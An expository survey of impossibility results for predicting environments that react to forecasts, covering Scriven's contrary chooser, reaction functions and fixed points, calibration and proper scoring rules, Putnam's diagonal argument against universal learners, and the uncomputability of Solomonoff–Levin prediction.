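# Predicting environments that react to the predictor: impossibility results and ways around them

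## What it means for an environment to react to a prediction

A *predictor*, or forecaster, is a rule that turns the record so far into a probability for the next outcome. A *reacting environment* is one whose outcomes depend on the predictor's forecast, or on a simulation of the predictor. For example, a newspaper that gives a bank a high chance of failing may lead depositors to withdraw their money, and a published poll can change how people vote. Most theories of forecasting instead assume that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome, as with a weather forecast. Philosophers, statisticians, economists and computer scientists have all studied reacting environments, often under different names. They share the worry that an environment with enough access to the predictor may be able to make it wrong every time.

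### A box that does the opposite

*Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) describes a simple reacting environment, a box with a red light and a green light. Someone enters a prediction of which light will come on, and the box flashes the other one. A few lines of ordinary deterministic code could run the box, yet every prediction entered into it turns out false.

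Ismael sets this box against an intelligence that the mathematician Laplace described in 1814, which knows the laws of physics and the state of every particle and so can calculate the entire future. If this intelligence has to feed its own prediction into the box, it fails, even though it knows every fact about how the box works.

The argument first appeared in philosophy with a person in place of the box. *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (Scriven, 1965) imagines a chooser who cares more about surprising the predictor than about any of the options. The argument is significant because it works without anyone telling the chooser the prediction. The chooser has the same information as the predictor, works out what a rational predictor would conclude from it, and then does something else.

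To prove this, suppose the shared information correctly implies that the chooser will take a certain option. The chooser can draw the same conclusion and so takes a different option, which contradicts the supposition. The information must therefore imply either a false prediction or none at all. Psychologists already knew that announcing a prediction can make it false, and they avoided this by keeping the prediction secret. Scriven claimed that secrecy does not help here, because no correct prediction can be derived from the shared information.

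Scriven also compared this strategy with choosing at random. With *n* options, a random choice leaves the predictor a 1/*n* chance of being right. Copying the prediction and defying it removes that chance, so the gain is *u*/*n*, where *u* is the value the chooser puts on surprise. The gain falls from *u*/2 with two options to *u*/100 with a hundred.

When there are only two options, a bystander could predict the chooser's action by assuming it will be the opposite of whatever the predictor says. But the chooser may want to defy the bystander as well, and Scriven notes that a chooser with *n* options can falsify up to *n* − 1 predictors at once. With *n* predictors, every option might be predicted by one of them. The predictor can't use the bystander's strategy, because the chooser copies and defies whatever prediction it finally settles on, after any number of reversals.

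### Who finishes calculating first

In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), Lewis and Richardson identified a hidden premise in Scriven's proof. To predict the chooser, the predictor has to work through the chooser's reasoning, which includes a copy of the predictor's own calculation. So the more calculation one side does, the more the other must do to finish. Scriven's argument assumes that both sides can finish, each given the amount of calculation the other actually has available. Lewis and Richardson call this the Compatibility Premise.

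Lewis and Richardson draw a chart with the chooser's capacity for calculation along the bottom and the predictor's up the side. The predictor finishes its calculation in one region, and the chooser finishes in another. Scriven's argument requires these regions to overlap, but Lewis and Richardson see no reason to think they do. Without an overlap, the result is much less striking. Either the predictor finishes and the chooser doesn't, so the prediction is right, or the predictor runs out of time, which a bigger computer would have fixed.

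The argument still fails if the chooser has unlimited time, because the predictor may then have unlimited time too. Unless the Compatibility Premise is true, both will calculate forever and the chooser will never choose.

This seems right as a criticism of Scriven, who wanted one person whom no predictor could predict. But Lewis and Richardson concede in a footnote the weaker claim that for any given predictor there is some chooser who defeats it. This is a substantial concession, because the chooser is picked after the predictor's limits are fixed and can have as much extra computing time as it needs. It follows that no single method of prediction works on everybody, even without the premise that both sides can finish their computations.

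In the example of the box with two lights, the predictor must give its forecast before the device acts. Ismael points out that speed and memory then don't matter, because the forecast is one of the causes of the outcome. The predictor would have to take its own forecast into account before arriving at it.

Since philosophers took the puzzle up again in 2010, much of the argument has depended on this difference between a private forecast and a disclosed one. Suppose a stranger types "green" into the box. The predictor, watching from across the room, can conclude that the red light will come on. It can also type "green" itself and write "red" on a slip of paper that the box never reads. The slip is correct, but typing "red" into the box would make that answer wrong. Dorst makes a related point in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability* about an intelligence watching from outside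 the universe. It could predict everything correctly because no device in the universe could respond to its predictions.

Philosophers still disagree about what the box implies for physics. Ismael argues that no system inside the universe could ever learn the universe's total state, so Laplace's intelligence can't exist as a part of the world. Dorst prefers the view that laws of nature summarize everything that ever happens, including the future, so an intelligence with such a box in its future can't yet know the laws. Takács goes further and concludes that scientific determinism contradicts itself, which is hard to accept because the box is a deterministic machine and runs without any contradiction. It just can't work properly and also receive a correct prediction of its own output. Dorst makes the same point and adds that the puzzle is therefore not, strictly speaking, a paradox.

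### The reaction function

So far the predictor has had to name one option. A forecaster can usually give a probability instead, and this changes the problem.

Scriven anticipated this move and replied that a contrary chooser can falsify statistical predictions too. If the prediction is that the chooser will pick from some group of options *r*% of the time, the chooser can pick from it (100 − *r*)% of the time. This works for every value of *r* except 50, where the rule makes the prediction come true. To falsify that prediction as well, the chooser would need an exception at 50, which would make the rule discontinuous.

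Suppose a predictor faces a series of yes-or-no events, one per round. In round *n* it states a probability *pₙ* between 0 and 1 that the event will happen. The outcome *yₙ* follows, equal to 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and both numbers are recorded. *Defensive forecasting and competitive on-line prediction* (Vovk, 2006) describes this protocol as a game between players named Forecaster and Reality.

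The *reaction function* *g* maps a published forecast *p* to the event's true probability after publication, *g*(*p*). For ordinary weather, *g* is constant because forecasts don't change the chance of rain. For Scriven's chooser, *g*(*p*) = 1 − *p*. A *fixed point* is a forecast with *g*(*p*) = *p*, so it is still correct after the environment has reacted to it.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give an example with three fixed points. A newspaper's AI publishes the probability *p* of a run on a bank, readers decide whether to withdraw their money, and the chance of a run becomes

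*g*(*p*) = *p* − 1.5 (*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9).

A forecast of 30% produces a run with probability 24.6%, so it is too high. A forecast of 75% produces one with probability about 77.2%, so it is too low. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are exactly right. The newspaper can therefore honestly print that the bank is probably safe or that it is likely to face a run, and be accurate in either case, so accuracy alone does not determine which forecast to print.

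Whether a fixed point exists depends largely on whether *g* is continuous, and a graph shows why. The graph of *g* lies in a square, with the forecast running from 0 to 1 along the bottom and the true probability from 0 to 1 up the side. The forecast equals the probability along the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right, so a fixed point is where the graph of *g* meets this diagonal.

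If *g* is continuous, meaning its curve can be drawn without lifting the pen, it must meet the diagonal somewhere. At the left edge the diagonal is at height 0, so the curve starts on or above it. At the right edge the diagonal is at height 1, so the curve ends on or below it. Scriven's 1 − *p*, a straight line from the top left corner to the bottom right, meets the diagonal at one half. This picture doesn't work for events with more than two outcomes, but Oesterheld and colleagues note that Brouwer's fixed-point theorem still guarantees a fixed point for any continuous reaction. If the true probabilities always shift by less than some fixed fraction of any shift in the forecast, there is only one fixed point.

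In the second graph, the event is certain when the forecast is below one half and impossible otherwise. The graph runs flat along the top of the square to the middle, then flat along the bottom. The diagonal passes through the gap without touching either line, so there is no fixed point, and every forecast is off by at least one half. A graph with a jump may still meet the diagonal somewhere else, but a fixed point is no longer guaranteed. Scriven thought that elections could have such a jump at 50%, where a poll's predicted winner changes, and raised this as an objection to Herbert Simon's proof that a public election forecast can be right.

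### How to score a forecaster

A single forecast of 70% can't be wrong, since both rain and sunshine are compatible with it. A long run of them can. A forecaster has good *calibration* if, among the occasions on which the forecast was *p*, the event happened in a share *p* of them. Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, measure the shortfall by taking each forecast value in turn, finding the gap between that value and the actual frequency, and averaging the gaps with weights for how often each value came up:

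*K* = Σ (*n*(*p*)/*N*) · |*ȳ*(*p*) − *p*|,

where *N* is the number of rounds, *n*(*p*) the number of times the forecast was *p*, and *ȳ*(*p*) the frequency of the event on those occasions. Say a forecaster gives 70% on sixty days, of which 45 turn out rainy, and 20% on forty days, of which 6 do. The frequencies are 75% and 15%, both gaps are 0.05, and so is the score.

Foster and Hart argue that calibration makes forecasts useful to people unfamiliar with the forecaster. For example, a traveller who carries an umbrella whenever the forecast chance of rain is above 70% can rely on any calibrated forecast in a new city without first learning the local forecaster's habits.

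But calibration alone is a weak requirement. If rain and sunshine alternate day by day, a forecaster who gives a 50% chance of rain every day has excellent calibration but doesn't help anyone tell the rainy days from the sunny ones. Loss functions reveal this failure because they score each round separately. The *squared loss* is (*y* − *p*)². The *log loss* is −ln *p* if the event happens and −ln(1 − *p*) if it doesn't. In this example, the 50% forecaster has a daily squared loss of 0.25 and a daily log loss of about 0.69, while a forecaster who spots the pattern and predicts it with certainty has zero loss under both. The two losses differ most on confident mistakes. Assigning probability 0 to something that then happens gives a squared loss of 1 and an infinite log loss.

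Both losses reward honesty when the forecast has no influence. If the event has probability *q*, the expected squared loss of forecasting *p* is

(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

When *q* is fixed, the second term is noise that the forecaster cannot affect, and the first term is zero only at *p* = *q*. A scoring method with this property is a *proper scoring rule*. In a reacting environment, *q* = *g*(*p*), so the forecast influences both terms.

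### What the environment has to go on

A reaction function describes an environment that responds to the current forecast in the same way every round. Many environments respond to less information than that, or to different information. We say an environment "knows" a fact if the rule that produces its outcomes can take that fact as an input. Four cases matter, and their implications depend on whether the predictor is deterministic or chooses its forecast at random.

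| What the environment knows | Deterministic predictor | Randomizing predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Past forecasts and outcomes only | It can only guess at the next forecast | It can only guess at the next forecast |
| The distribution the predictor draws from | It has the forecast, which carries all the probability | It has the odds of each forecast but not the draw |
| The predictor's program | It can run the program and get the forecast, given time | It can calculate the odds but not the draw |
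| The published forecast | It has the forecast | It has the forecast |

Foster and Hart (2018), in *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics*, use the word "leaky" for the last row, where the forecast is revealed before the outcome. They observe that a deterministic forecast is effectively leaky from the start, because anyone who has the procedure and the record can compute it. Keeping the forecast secret therefore helps only if the procedure is also secret or the forecaster randomizes.

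The right-hand column holds only if the randomness is real. Computers usually produce random numbers from a deterministic formula and a starting value, and an environment that has both can compute the draw. An environment that works from the program must finish running it before the outcome is due, so the question that Lewis and Richardson put to Scriven also applies to the third row, but not to the fourth.

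The third row also implies that an environment can defeat a predictor without any contact with it, even if every outcome was fixed before anyone switched the predictor on.

Laplace's rule of succession forecasts the probability that the next term in a sequence of zeros and ones is 1. It adds 1 to the number of ones so far, then divides by the number of rounds so far plus 2. We can build a sequence that opposes the rule by making each term 1 if the rule's forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise. The first forecast is 1/2, so the first term is 0. The next forecast is 1/3, so the next term is 1. The forecast then returns to 1/2, which makes the third term 0, and falls to 2/5, which makes the fourth term 1. The sequence keeps alternating between 0 and 1 forever.

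This sequence could be written down years before it is shown to a computer running Laplace's rule, and the rule would still never favour the right answer. Vovk calls such an environment "oblivious" because its outcomes don't depend on its opponent's moves. It "reacts" only in the sense that the rule generating it contains a copy of the predictor. It works against only that predictor, and its pattern is simple enough for a child to spot by the sixth term.

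A *diagonal argument* is a proof that takes a given method and builds a case on which that method fails. The name comes from a technique for constructing something that differs from every item on a list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008) traces the technique to Georg Cantor in 1891 and illustrates it with a number that differs from the first number on a list in its first decimal place, from the second in its second place, and so on, so it can't be on the list.

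### Computable and limit-computable

A sequence is *computable* if some program, given any *n*, outputs the *n*th term and halts. A predictor is computable if some program, given any finite record, outputs the forecast and halts. For simplicity, forecasts are fractions, so a program can always determine whether one is below one half. If the predictor is computable, so is the sequence that opposes it, because computing each term only requires running the predictor on the earlier terms and flipping its answer.

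For some well-defined questions, no program can always give the right answer. The standard example is whether an arbitrary program will ever halt. As Dorst points out, Alan Turing's proof uses the box with two lights in another form. Suppose a program could always answer the question. Then one could write a second program that uses the first to predict its own behavior and does the opposite, looping forever if the answer is "halts" and halting if the answer is "never halts".

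The halting question can still be answered in a weaker sense. Something is *limit-computable* if a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the correct answer, though the program may never be able to tell that it has settled. For the halting question, the guessing program can start with "never halts", run the program under study, and switch to "halts" if that program halts. The guess changes at most once and always ends up correct. But someone who still sees "never halts" after a billion steps cannot tell from the guesses alone whether that answer is final.

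## Putnam's sequence, which defeats any computable predictor

Laplace's rule fails on the simple sequence that opposes it, and switching to another computable rule would not solve the problem. In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam proved that every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence. He was arguing against Rudolf Carnap, who wanted a formula for the degree to which evidence confirms a hypothesis. Putnam reasoned that if such a formula existed, a computer running it would be the cleverest possible learning machine.

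### Two demands on a universal method

Sterkenburg, in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (2018), states the two demands that Putnam placed on such a machine:

1. It learns every computable pattern. On any computable sequence, its probability for the actual next term eventually rises above one half and stays there.
2. It is itself computable.

Putnam justified the first demand by arguing that scientists would eventually notice any computable pattern, so a formula meant to capture their reasoning should detect it too. The second demand is a minimal condition for counting as a method, since it allows unlimited time and memory.

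Carnap rejected the first demand. One of Putnam's examples was a sequence with a special value at exactly the prime-numbered positions, and Carnap replied that no physicist would take such a law seriously. He wanted to consider only laws in which each term depends on a fixed number of terms just before it. This restriction removes the conflict, because a computable predictor can learn all such laws by counting what followed each stretch of preceding terms. But Laplace's rule can still fail on a sequence where each term depends only on the previous one.

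To prove that the two demands are incompatible, we take any computable predictor and build its opposing sequence, as for Laplace's rule. At each step, the next term is whichever of 0 and 1 the predictor assigns the lower probability, or 0 if they tie. That probability is at most one half, because the two add up to 1.

This sequence is computable because the predictor is, but the predictor never gives the actual next term a probability above one half. The predictor therefore fails to learn a computable pattern, so no computable predictor can learn every computable pattern.

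The construction can also begin after any finite record. Even if a predictor has been right a million times in a row, the sequence has a computable continuation on which the predictor does no better than chance.

Putnam believed that a different kind of method could meet both demands. As scientists propose hypotheses over time, the method always accepts the earliest proposal that fits all the data so far. If anyone proposes the true hypothesis, the method eventually settles on it. Sterkenburg, building on earlier critics, replies that this method gets its hypotheses from outside. If we count the stream of proposals as part of the method, Putnam's own proof applies, because no program can list all the computable hypotheses. If we don't, then a method based on probabilities should be allowed the same outside help. This reply seems correct, and it makes the theorem more general than Putnam intended,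 because the problem then affects every rule for prediction, including those that don't use Carnap's probabilities.

### What the failure costs Laplace's rule

After *k* ones in *n* terms, Laplace's rule gives a probability of (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2) that the next term is a one, and its opposing sequence is 010101... We can measure the error of its forecasts in bits, using log loss with base 2 logarithms. A forecast that gave the actual outcome a probability of one half has a loss of one bit.

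| Term | Forecast for 1 | Actual term | Probability it received | Loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1.00 |
| 2nd | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 1.58 |
| 3rd | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1.00 |
| 4th | 2/5 | 1 | 2/5 | 1.32 |
| 5th | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1.00 |
| 6th | 3/7 | 1 | 3/7 | 1.22 |

The predictor never assigns the actual term a probability above one half, so it loses at least one bit at every step. Its total loss is about 103 bits after a hundred terms and about 1,005 after a thousand, while a program that alternates between predicting 0 and 1 loses nothing on the same sequence.

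Even a predictor that ignores the data and always forecasts 50% does slightly better here, losing exactly 1,000 bits after a thousand terms. But that predictor has its own opposing sequence, which is 000000... because every forecast is a tie. Laplace's rule loses only about 10 bits on the first thousand terms of that sequence.

We could try to repair Laplace's rule by averaging it with the alternating program, giving each a weight of one half. The repaired predictor learns 010101..., but it has a new opposing sequence. Its first forecast for 1 is 1/4, so the first term is 1. This refutes the alternating program, so all later forecasts come from Laplace's rule alone, and the sequence continues 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, .... Adding a third program to handle this sequence would create another opposing sequence.

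### A mixture of every computable forecaster

The natural next step is to average all the computable predictors. Ray Solomonoff proposed this in 1964 as one of several models of prediction, without knowing of Putnam's work. Leonid Levin made Solomonoff's ideas rigorous around 1970.

To take the average, we first describe each predictor by the probabilities it gives to whole records. A *measure* *μ* assigns each finite record *x* a probability *μ*(*x*) that the sequence begins with *x*. The empty record has probability 1, and *μ*(*x*0) + *μ*(*x*1) = *μ*(*x*), since either a 0 or a 1 must follow *x*. After *x*, the predictor gives probability *μ*(*x*1)/*μ*(*x*) that the next term is 1.

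There are only countably many programs, so the computable measures can be numbered *μ*₁, *μ*₂, and so on. Give each a positive weight *w*(*i*), with the weights adding up to at most 1. The mixture is

*ξ*(*x*) = Σ *w*(*i*) *μᵢ*(*x*).

Its forecasts automatically give more influence to the measures that have predicted well so far.

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, gives a short proof that the mixture does almost as well as any measure in it. A predictor's total log loss on *x* is −log *μ*(*x*), because multiplying its successive forecasts gives *μ*(*x*). The mixture is a sum of positive terms, so *ξ*(*x*) is at least as large as any single term *w*(*i*)*μᵢ*(*x*). Taking logarithms gives

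−log *ξ*(*x*) − (−log *μᵢ*(*x*)) ≤ −log *w*(*i*).

The left side is the mixture's *regret*, its extra loss compared with predictor *i*. The bound holds for every sequence, whatever its length or source. If the alternating program has a weight of 1/1,024, the mixture's total loss on 010101... never exceeds 10 bits. Each forecast that gives the actual term a probability of one half or less adds at least one bit of loss, so the mixture can make at most ten such forecasts.

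The mixture therefore meets Putnam's first demand, so by Putnam's theorem it must fail the second. It can't be computed because any list of measures that a program could produce would leave out some computable measure. Some programs give sensible probabilities for a billion records and then run forever on the next one, and no program can reliably distinguish these from programs that always give an answer.

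Sterkenburg distinguishes two reasons for wanting this mixture. One is the belief that nature is computable, which is hard to check. The other is that forecasters are limited to computable methods, whether or not nature is computable, so a method that nearly matches all of them is as good as anyone could ask for. Hans Reichenbach defended induction in a similar way, arguing that we can't show that induction will succeed, but we may be able to show that it succeeds if any method does. The second reason is more attractive because the regret bound needs no assumption about the data. But the mixture is not one of the computable methods it competes with, so forecasters limited to those methods can't use it.

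### Programs that may never answer

Levin's solution was to allow programs that get stuck. An analogy with ordinary functions shows why this might help. No program can list all the computable functions that return an answer for every input. If one listed them as *f*₁, *f*₂, ..., then *g*(*i*) = *fᵢ*(*i*) + 1 would also always return an answer, but it would differ from every function on the list. It is easy to list all programs, including those that sometimes run forever, and *g* may then be on the list because it can run forever when given its own position in the list.

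A machine that reads a stream of coin flips and prints zeros and ones, without erasing any, has some probability *ν*(*x*) of producing output that begins with the string *x*. Some streams may make it print *x* and then nothing more, so *ν*(*x*0) + *ν*(*x*1) can be less than *ν*(*x*). A function that can fall short in this way is called a *semi-measure*.

A program can approach *ν*(*x*) from below by trying more and more streams for longer and longer and adding up the probabilities of those that have printed *x*. The total never falls, but the program can't compute how far it still is from *ν*(*x*). We call a quantity with this property *semi-computable*.

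The class of semi-computable semi-measures contains a universal member. Number all the machines, and build one more machine that uses its first few coin flips to pick a machine *i* and then feeds the remaining flips to it. The output probabilities of this machine are

*M*(*x*) = Σ *w*(*i*) *νᵢ*(*x*),

where *w*(*i*) is the chance of picking machine *i*. So the mixture of the whole class is itself a member of the class. The earlier proof of the regret bound still works and covers every member. The function *M* is the *Solomonoff–Levin* semi-measure, and there are infinitely many versions of it, one for each way of numbering the machines.

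Putnam's construction doesn't work directly on *M*, because choosing the next term requires establishing that some probability is at most one half. Approximating a number from below can show that it exceeds one half, but never that it doesn't.

### Diagonalization returns

A forecast, however, is a ratio, *M*(*x*1)/*M*(*x*), and a ratio of two rising numbers can fall. Suppose the lower bounds computed so far are 0.02 for the numerator and 0.03 for the denominator, giving a forecast of about 67%. If more computation raises the denominator's bound to 0.05 and leaves the numerator's unchanged, the forecast drops to 40%.

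Sterkenburg proves that no program can approach the forecasts from below. If one could, we could use it to build a sequence as follows.

The sequence starts with a run of ones. Because 1111... is computable, the predictor learns it, and after some number of ones its forecast for another 1 exceeds one half. The program approaches its forecasts from below, so we can confirm this in finite time. We search all run lengths in parallel until we find one after which the forecast exceeds one half, and we place a 0 after a run of that length. Then we start a new run of ones. If the sequence continued with ones forever from here, it would also be computable, so the forecast for 1 must again exceed one half at some point, and we place another 0 there. Repeating this gives runs of ones separated by single zeros.

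This sequence is computable and has infinitely many zeros, but the predictor gives 1 a probability above one half before each of them. So the predictor never learns the sequence. Since *M* learns every computable sequence, the program we assumed can't exist.

*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) contains the first proof of this result, using a different method. Sterkenburg points out that the proof with runs of ones is close to Putnam's original argument. Putnam's own version of the second demand required only a way to compute how many confirming cases would push the forecast above one half. A predictor with semi-computable forecasts would satisfy this.

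The forecasts are still limit-computable, but the guesses can move both up and down. No program can approach the forecasts steadily from above either, according to *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015), which studies a theoretical agent that plans with predictions of this kind.

Putnam's first construction still works if we accept every limit-computable predictor as a legitimate method and look for the best one. A computer with an added device that correctly determines whether any ordinary program halts can calculate any limit-computable predictor's forecasts, so it can also build the sequence that contradicts them. That sequence is also limit-computable, so the predictor fails on a pattern at its own level of computability.

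A stronger device could answer halting questions about computers that have the first device, and we could continue this way forever. Sterkenburg shows that at every level of this hierarchy, one or the other of the two constructions rules out a universal predictor.

### Whether the ideal is useful

Sterkenburg concludes that "Putnam's argument stands" and that no universal learning machine exists. Solomonoff–Levin prediction could still be defended as the best available compromise, since it learns everything computable and is itself only slightly beyond what is computable. Sterkenburg answers that if a universal learner must both learn everything computable and be computable, a method that narrowly misses the second requirement still fails.

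Defenders of the theory usually claim instead that algorithmic probability is an ideal that real methods approach as they get more computing power. Solomonoff wrote in 1997 that it could be a "gold standard" for induction in this sense. The usual approximation limits how many steps each program may run, and it gets closer to the original definition as the limit increases.

A forecaster who follows this advice must eventually stop calculating and announce a number. If a computable rule decides when to stop, the whole procedure is a computable predictor, and Putnam's construction produces a sequence that defeats it. If no computable rule decides, the forecaster has no procedure that anyone could follow. Either way, the approximation loses the guarantee that made the ideal attractive.

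Sterkenburg adds that the advice to approximate the ideal doesn't rule out any computable predictor. The definition of *M* leaves the numbering of the machines open, so for any computable predictor we can choose a numbering and a step limit that make this predictor the approximation. Different versions of *M* come to agree as data accumulate (with probability 1, if the data come from a computable process), but two computable approximations need not. So a defender who answers the charge of incomputability by pointing to approximations can't also use long-run agreement to answer the charge that the numbering is arbitrary, as defenders often do.

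These objections seem to rule out using the theory to choose between actual predictors. The regret bound still correctly describes what unlimited computation could achieve. It also gives a clear sense in which more computing power helps, since with the numbering fixed, larger limits let the approximations learn more patterns. Sterkenburg thinks this amounts to the advice to consider as many hypotheses as possible, which doesn't require so much mathematics.

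The dispute has some relevance to machine learning, where researchers have cited Solomonoff induction to try to explain why neural networks do well on new data. One group found in 2025 that certain networks favour simple functions and suggested a link to Solomonoff's theory. Sterkenburg recommends studying the assumptions built into these networks, because every computable learner must make assumptions that fail on some data.

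### Probabilities for statements of arithmetic

So far the task has been to predict zeros and ones. Putnam also wanted an inductive logic that assigns probabilities to statements in a language rich enough for science. Such a language would have to include at least arithmetic. In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) ask how close to computable such probabilities can be.

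They start from a framework that Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir published in 1982, in which every truth of arithmetic has probability 1. No formula of arithmetic can define such probabilities, because it would then also define the set of true statements of arithmetic, and Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can do that. Therefore no program can compute these probabilities, and neither can a device at any level of the hierarchy of halting devices.

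Mercier and colleagues trace the problem to a reasonable-looking condition: the probability that some number has a property equals the limit, as *n* grows, of the probability that at least one of the first *n* numbers has it. This condition alone forces every true arithmetical statement to have probability 1 and every false one to have probability 0. Dropping it also requires dropping the assumption that the language refers only to the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2, and so on.

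A weaker requirement is that a statement has probability 1 if the standard axioms of arithmetic prove it. Limit-computable probabilities can meet this requirement. One construction goes through all statements in order and accepts each one unless the axioms and the statements already accepted refute it. Accepted statements get probability 1 and the rest get probability 0. Averaging several such assignments, each starting from different assumptions about the observable facts, gives probabilities that change with evidence.

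It is impossible to do better than this. If a program could approach the probabilities steadily from below or above, one could use them to compute a consistent set of statements that includes the axioms and settles every question of arithmetic. Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules that out.

Mercier and colleagues don't think limit-computable probabilities are good enough for reasoning. At any finite stage of the calculation, the current guess may be far too high or far too low. Statisticians also rely on long-run results, but they often know how fast their estimates improve with more data, and no such rate is available here.

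This adds to Putnam's theorem because the obstacle appears before any data arrive and without a sequence built to defeat the predictor. It arises from requiring the probabilities to respect all of logic from the start. Mercier and colleagues suggest relaxing this requirement but leave open how computable probabilities could come to respect logic gradually, which logical inductors are designed to do.

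### Learning the regular part of an irregular sequence

The Solomonoff–Levin guarantee applies when the whole sequence is computable, or comes from a computable random process. But many sequences are only partly regular. Suppose the terms in odd positions are arbitrary and each term in an even position repeats the one before it, as in 00 11 11 00 11. A child would soon learn to predict the even terms. But if no program can generate the odd terms, the whole sequence isn't computable and the guarantee doesn't apply.

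Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, proved that a version of the predictor does learn the repeated terms. Their theorem covers any computable rule that takes the record as input and either outputs the next term or abstains. If the rule is never wrong on a given sequence, the predictor's probability for the correct term approaches 1 on the terms the rule outputs, whatever the other terms are.

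Some programs print the record so far and then a wrong term. We can use the rule to detect the first wrong term, and so convert each of these programs into one that stops there. As the record gets longer, programs that print exactly one finite string and stop have a share of the total probability that shrinks to zero, so the wrong term's share does too.

Since *M* loses probability to machines that get stuck, its forecasts for 0 and 1 can add up to less than 1. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane rescale them to add up to 1, as Solomonoff had done, and the result depends on this step. Without it, the probability of the correct term does not approach 1 on some sequences of repeated terms.

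The 2011 proof relied on an unpublished theorem for the vanishing share, which four other mathematicians had communicated privately. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) could not find a public version of the theorem. In *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, they give a different proof for patterns that a program can always check, and they measure how fast the predictor learns.

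The error is the probability given to the wrong term. On a fully computable sequence, the sum of the errors is finite and at most roughly proportional to the length of the program that generates the sequence. On sequences of repeated terms, Bauwens and Kuznetsov show that the sum of the errors on the repeated terms can be infinite, but that it is always finite if each error is first raised to any fixed power greater than 1. The sum of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, for example, is infinite, but the sum of their squares is finite. The proven bound on the sum of powers is also much weaker than the bound for computable sequences, because it grows exponentially with the length of the program that describes the pattern.

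Bauwens and Kuznetsov illustrate the infinite sum by asking whether the sun will keep rising. Let every even term be 0, meaning that the sun rose, and let a black box supply the odd terms. Whatever the box outputs, the forecast probability that the sun will fail to rise tomorrow approaches zero. But for some outputs it does so slowly enough that the product of the forecast probabilities for all future sunrises is zero. The predictor would then assign a vanishing probability to failure on each new day, but probability one to the sun eventually failing to rise. No program can produce such an output, and any computable random process produces one with probability zero.

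The same mathematics applies to classification, where a learner predicts each input's label and then sees the correct one. A rule that separates black-and-white films from colour ones may be simple even though no simple process generates the films. For such a rule that runs within a fixed computable time limit, Bauwens and Kuznetsov replace the exponential bound with a polynomial one. If the predictor is told in advance which terms are inputs, and so doesn't have to predict them, even the plain sum of its errors on the labels is finite.

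The arbitrary terms may depend on the predictor, which matters for reacting environments. Suppose an environment sets each odd-numbered term to the value that the predictor gives a lower probability, then repeats that value as the next term. The predictor gives every odd-numbered term a probability of at most one half but still learns to predict the even-numbered terms.

### An environment that calls the Solomonoff predictor

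Why does the predictor never learn the odd terms in this example, even though the rule behind them is so short? The rule is the one from the box with two lights, applied to the Solomonoff predictor's own forecasts.

If the environment follows this rule on every term, no program can generate the resulting sequence. If one could, the Solomonoff predictor, which learns every computable sequence, would eventually give the actual next term a probability above one half. But the environment always picks a term to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. The sequence therefore lies outside the class that the predictor is guaranteed to learn.

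The short rule is misleading because one of its steps is to obtain the predictor's forecast, which no program can do. The forecasts are only limit-computable, so an environment that can obtain them has more computing power than any hypothesis in the predictor's class.

Any environment we could build would have to call a computable approximation of the Solomonoff predictor instead. The sequence is then computable, so the true Solomonoff predictor would learn it, with a limit on its total loss set by the weight it gives to the environment's program. But the predictor in use is the approximation, which gives every term of the sequence a probability of at most one half. Guaranteeing success against an environment that can call the predictor would require a class of hypotheses that contains its own predictor, which Putnam's construction rules out at every level of the hierarchy.

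## Weather that contradicts the forecast, and the forecaster who randomizes

Putnam's construction targets computable predictors, because only they produce a computable opposing sequence. A forecaster can aim for calibration on any sequence, computable or not, so the same construction defeats every deterministic forecaster with that goal, including uncomputable ones.

### Rain whenever the forecast is low

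The statistician Philip Dawid described the simplest case in 1985, in which it rains on exactly the days when the forecast chance of rain is below one half. Suppose a forecaster says 30% on some days and 80% on others. It rains on all the 30% days and none of the 80% days, so the gaps between forecast and frequency are 0.7 and 0.8. Dawid's rule is the earlier reaction function with a jump at one half, under which every forecast is off by at least one half. The calibration error *K* is the average of these gaps, so it is also at least one half.

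Laplace's rule shows how easy this failure is to miss. On its opposing sequence, 010101..., the rule's forecasts approach 50%, and it rains half the time. But every forecast of exactly 50% comes before a dry day, and every forecast below 50% comes before a wet one. *K* stays above one half because it measures the error separately for each forecast value.

Dawid's example also works with a much cruder test than *K*. Belot, in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical*, sorts the days into two groups, those with forecasts below one half and the rest, and compares the average forecast in each group with the frequency of rain. Under Dawid's rule it rains on every day in the first group and never in the second, so the averages are still off by at least one half. The example therefore doesn't depend on a defect in tests like *K* that Lehrer (2001) points out in *Any Inspection is Manipulable*. A forecaster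 who never repeats a number can fail such a test even when every forecast is the true probability, because each forecast is then compared with a single day.

Another statistician, David Oakes, had proved the general theorem that no deterministic method is calibrated on every sequence. The title of his paper, *Self-calibrating priors do not exist*, refers to Bayesian forecasters, who assign a probability to every possible sequence of weather and update daily. Dawid had proved in 1982 that such a forecaster is always certain of being calibrated. The two theorems are compatible because a Bayesian can give total probability zero to the sequences on which the forecasts fail.

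Those sequences are rare in some senses but not others. Mark Schervish showed in 1985 that each method fails on uncountably many sequences. Belot strengthened this by proving that the sequences on which a given method succeeds form a *meagre* set, which topologists regard as negligibly small. A meagre set is a union of countably many nowhere dense sets. A set of sequences is nowhere dense if any finite record can be extended so that no continuation of the extended record lies in the set.

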